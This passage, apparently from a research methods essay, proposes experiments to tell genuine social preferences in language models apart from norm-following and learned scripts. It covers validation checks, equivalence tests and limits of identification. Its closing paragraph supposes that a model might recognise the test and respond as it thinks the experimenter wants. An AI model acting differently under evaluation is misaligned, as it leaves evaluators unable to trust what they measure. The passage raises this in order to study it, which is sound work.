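| Unfamiliar story | 1.75 | 98% | 98% |
| New labels in an unfamiliar story | 0.75 | 98% | 2% |
| Reversed payoffs | −1.00 | 0% | 20% |

The new labels separate the agents most clearly, because they change what is appropriate without changing the payoffs. The norm-follower also shares less after unkindness, 60% of the time when the recipient destroys units and 99% when a computer does, even though its *r* is zero. It is following the norm in this invented society, where people find it more acceptable to keep everything from someone who has behaved badly. An experimenter who didn't measure the ratings again would mistake this for reciprocity.

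Switching to an unfamiliar story has almost no effect on its own, because the script and the norm both favour sharing. When the new labels put the two in conflict, the same switch lowers sharing from 21% to 2%, and the script accounts for the difference. The script also has an effect under reversed payoffs, where the norm-follower still hands over half in 20% of choices although this harms both players.

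An agent could also have both motives. With β = 0.35 and γ = 2, it would gain the same 2 units of utility from sharing at baseline but would share half the time under the new labels.

### Checks on the method

The first check is to run the method on simulated agents with known parameters. If the method cannot distinguish agents with β = 0.7 and γ = 0 from agents with β = 0.35 and γ = 2, the ratings follow the payoffs too closely and the experiment needs new descriptions.

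The second check uses models with planted preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* trained Llama 3.1 8B towards risk-aversion values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, then estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456 from new choices. These estimates are close, off by 13% and about 1%, but both errors are more than three times the reported standard error. Social preferences may be harder to plant. When Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o to be Kantian, their estimates also showed an aversion to being ahead that they had not planted. At least one planted agent should follow a fixed rule, such as handing over half regardless of what anyone receives.

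Each version of a treatment should also be tested in many wordings and with the options in both orders, because order alone greatly changed some models' cooperation in Bin Tareaf's tests. In the study of risk preferences, nine of twelve models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means treating two identical options equally. Offering two identical divisions would reveal the same bias in this experiment. Researchers should also include comprehension questions and report the rate of invalid answers, which only four of the twelve studies reviewed by Wang and colleagues did.

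Finally, the fitted function has to predict choices in games that the researcher did not use to fit it. New questions of the same kind are too easy a test. Zhou and Ackerman predicted 94% of held-out choices between pairs of outcomes, yet the models did not write better when doing so would bring about outcomes they favoured. Abels and colleagues tested their elicitation tasks more strictly by holding out one whole task at a time. In one version, they also removed any training question with the same payoffs as a held-out one. A trust game and an invoice dispute would be good held-out cases for the combined test.

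### A rule for interpreting the results

The main rival is a pure norm model, which keeps only the agent's own payoff, the ratings, noise and the script. It should have a single γ for all treatments. This is a fair demand, because the published version of Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* reports that people's weights on norms and money are fairly constant across experiments. Researchers should fix the following steps before collecting data:

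1. Draw no conclusion about motives if the model misunderstands the rules, or takes 8 units over 10 when the other player gets 10 either way.
2. If the pure norm model predicts the held-out games as well as the full function does, don't credit the model with an other-regarding preference.
3. Credit it with one only if α, β or *e* improves those predictions, and if the choices stay nearly the same when labels, audience and story change but payoffs don't.
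4. Attribute part of the sharing to reciprocity, reputation or a script if *r*, *v* or ψ is clearly above zero and the matching treatment changes the choices as predicted.
5. If none of these conclusions holds, report that the motive is undetermined.

A model can meet the conditions for several motives at once. The mixed agent above has a nonzero β, but it would fail step 3 because its sharing falls by half under new labels. Researchers should therefore report the estimated weights as well as the verdict.

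A statistically insignificant difference is not enough for step 3, because a small experiment would rarely detect a real difference. Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests, which require the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside a margin chosen in advance. For dictator gifts, the margin was 5 percentage points either side of the human average.

The same margin would suit comparisons between treatments, but only with many wordings. Suppose that sharing varies by 10 points across wordings and by 5 across repeats. With ten wordings and ten repeats of each per treatment, the interval for the difference between two treatments extends about 7.5 points either way, which is too wide for the model ever to pass. Using forty wordings with two answers each reduces this to about 3.9 points and takes 80 answers per treatment instead of 100.

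### What the test could not settle

Suppose a model has learned the norm "do whatever gives everyone the largest total". The appropriateness of an action is then proportional to the total payoff, so *N*(*a*) = *cT* for some constant *c*. The terms *eT* and γ*N*(*a*) add up to (*e* + γ*c*)*T*, and we can estimate only the sum *e* + γ*c* from the model's choices. New labels don't separate the two motives, because this norm requires the same action under every description. A norm of maximising other people's welfare would likewise lead to the same choices as a strong altruistic preference in every situation.

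An experimenter could announce that the norm no longer applies. A norm-follower should then stop sharing, but a model with a real preference might stop too, because developers train models to follow instructions.

Human ratings can also miss a norm that only the model holds. If a developer has taught the model to favour equality in every setting, and the public has no such rule, the estimates will show a high β and a low γ. The model would then meet every condition for an other-regarding preference, even though it was following a rule and would behave differently if its developer taught it another one.

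A model might also recognise that all the treatments, including the unfamiliar story, are parts of a test, and respond to payoffs the way it thinks the experimenter wants. Held-out tasks that look like ordinary work make this less likely but can't rule it out.
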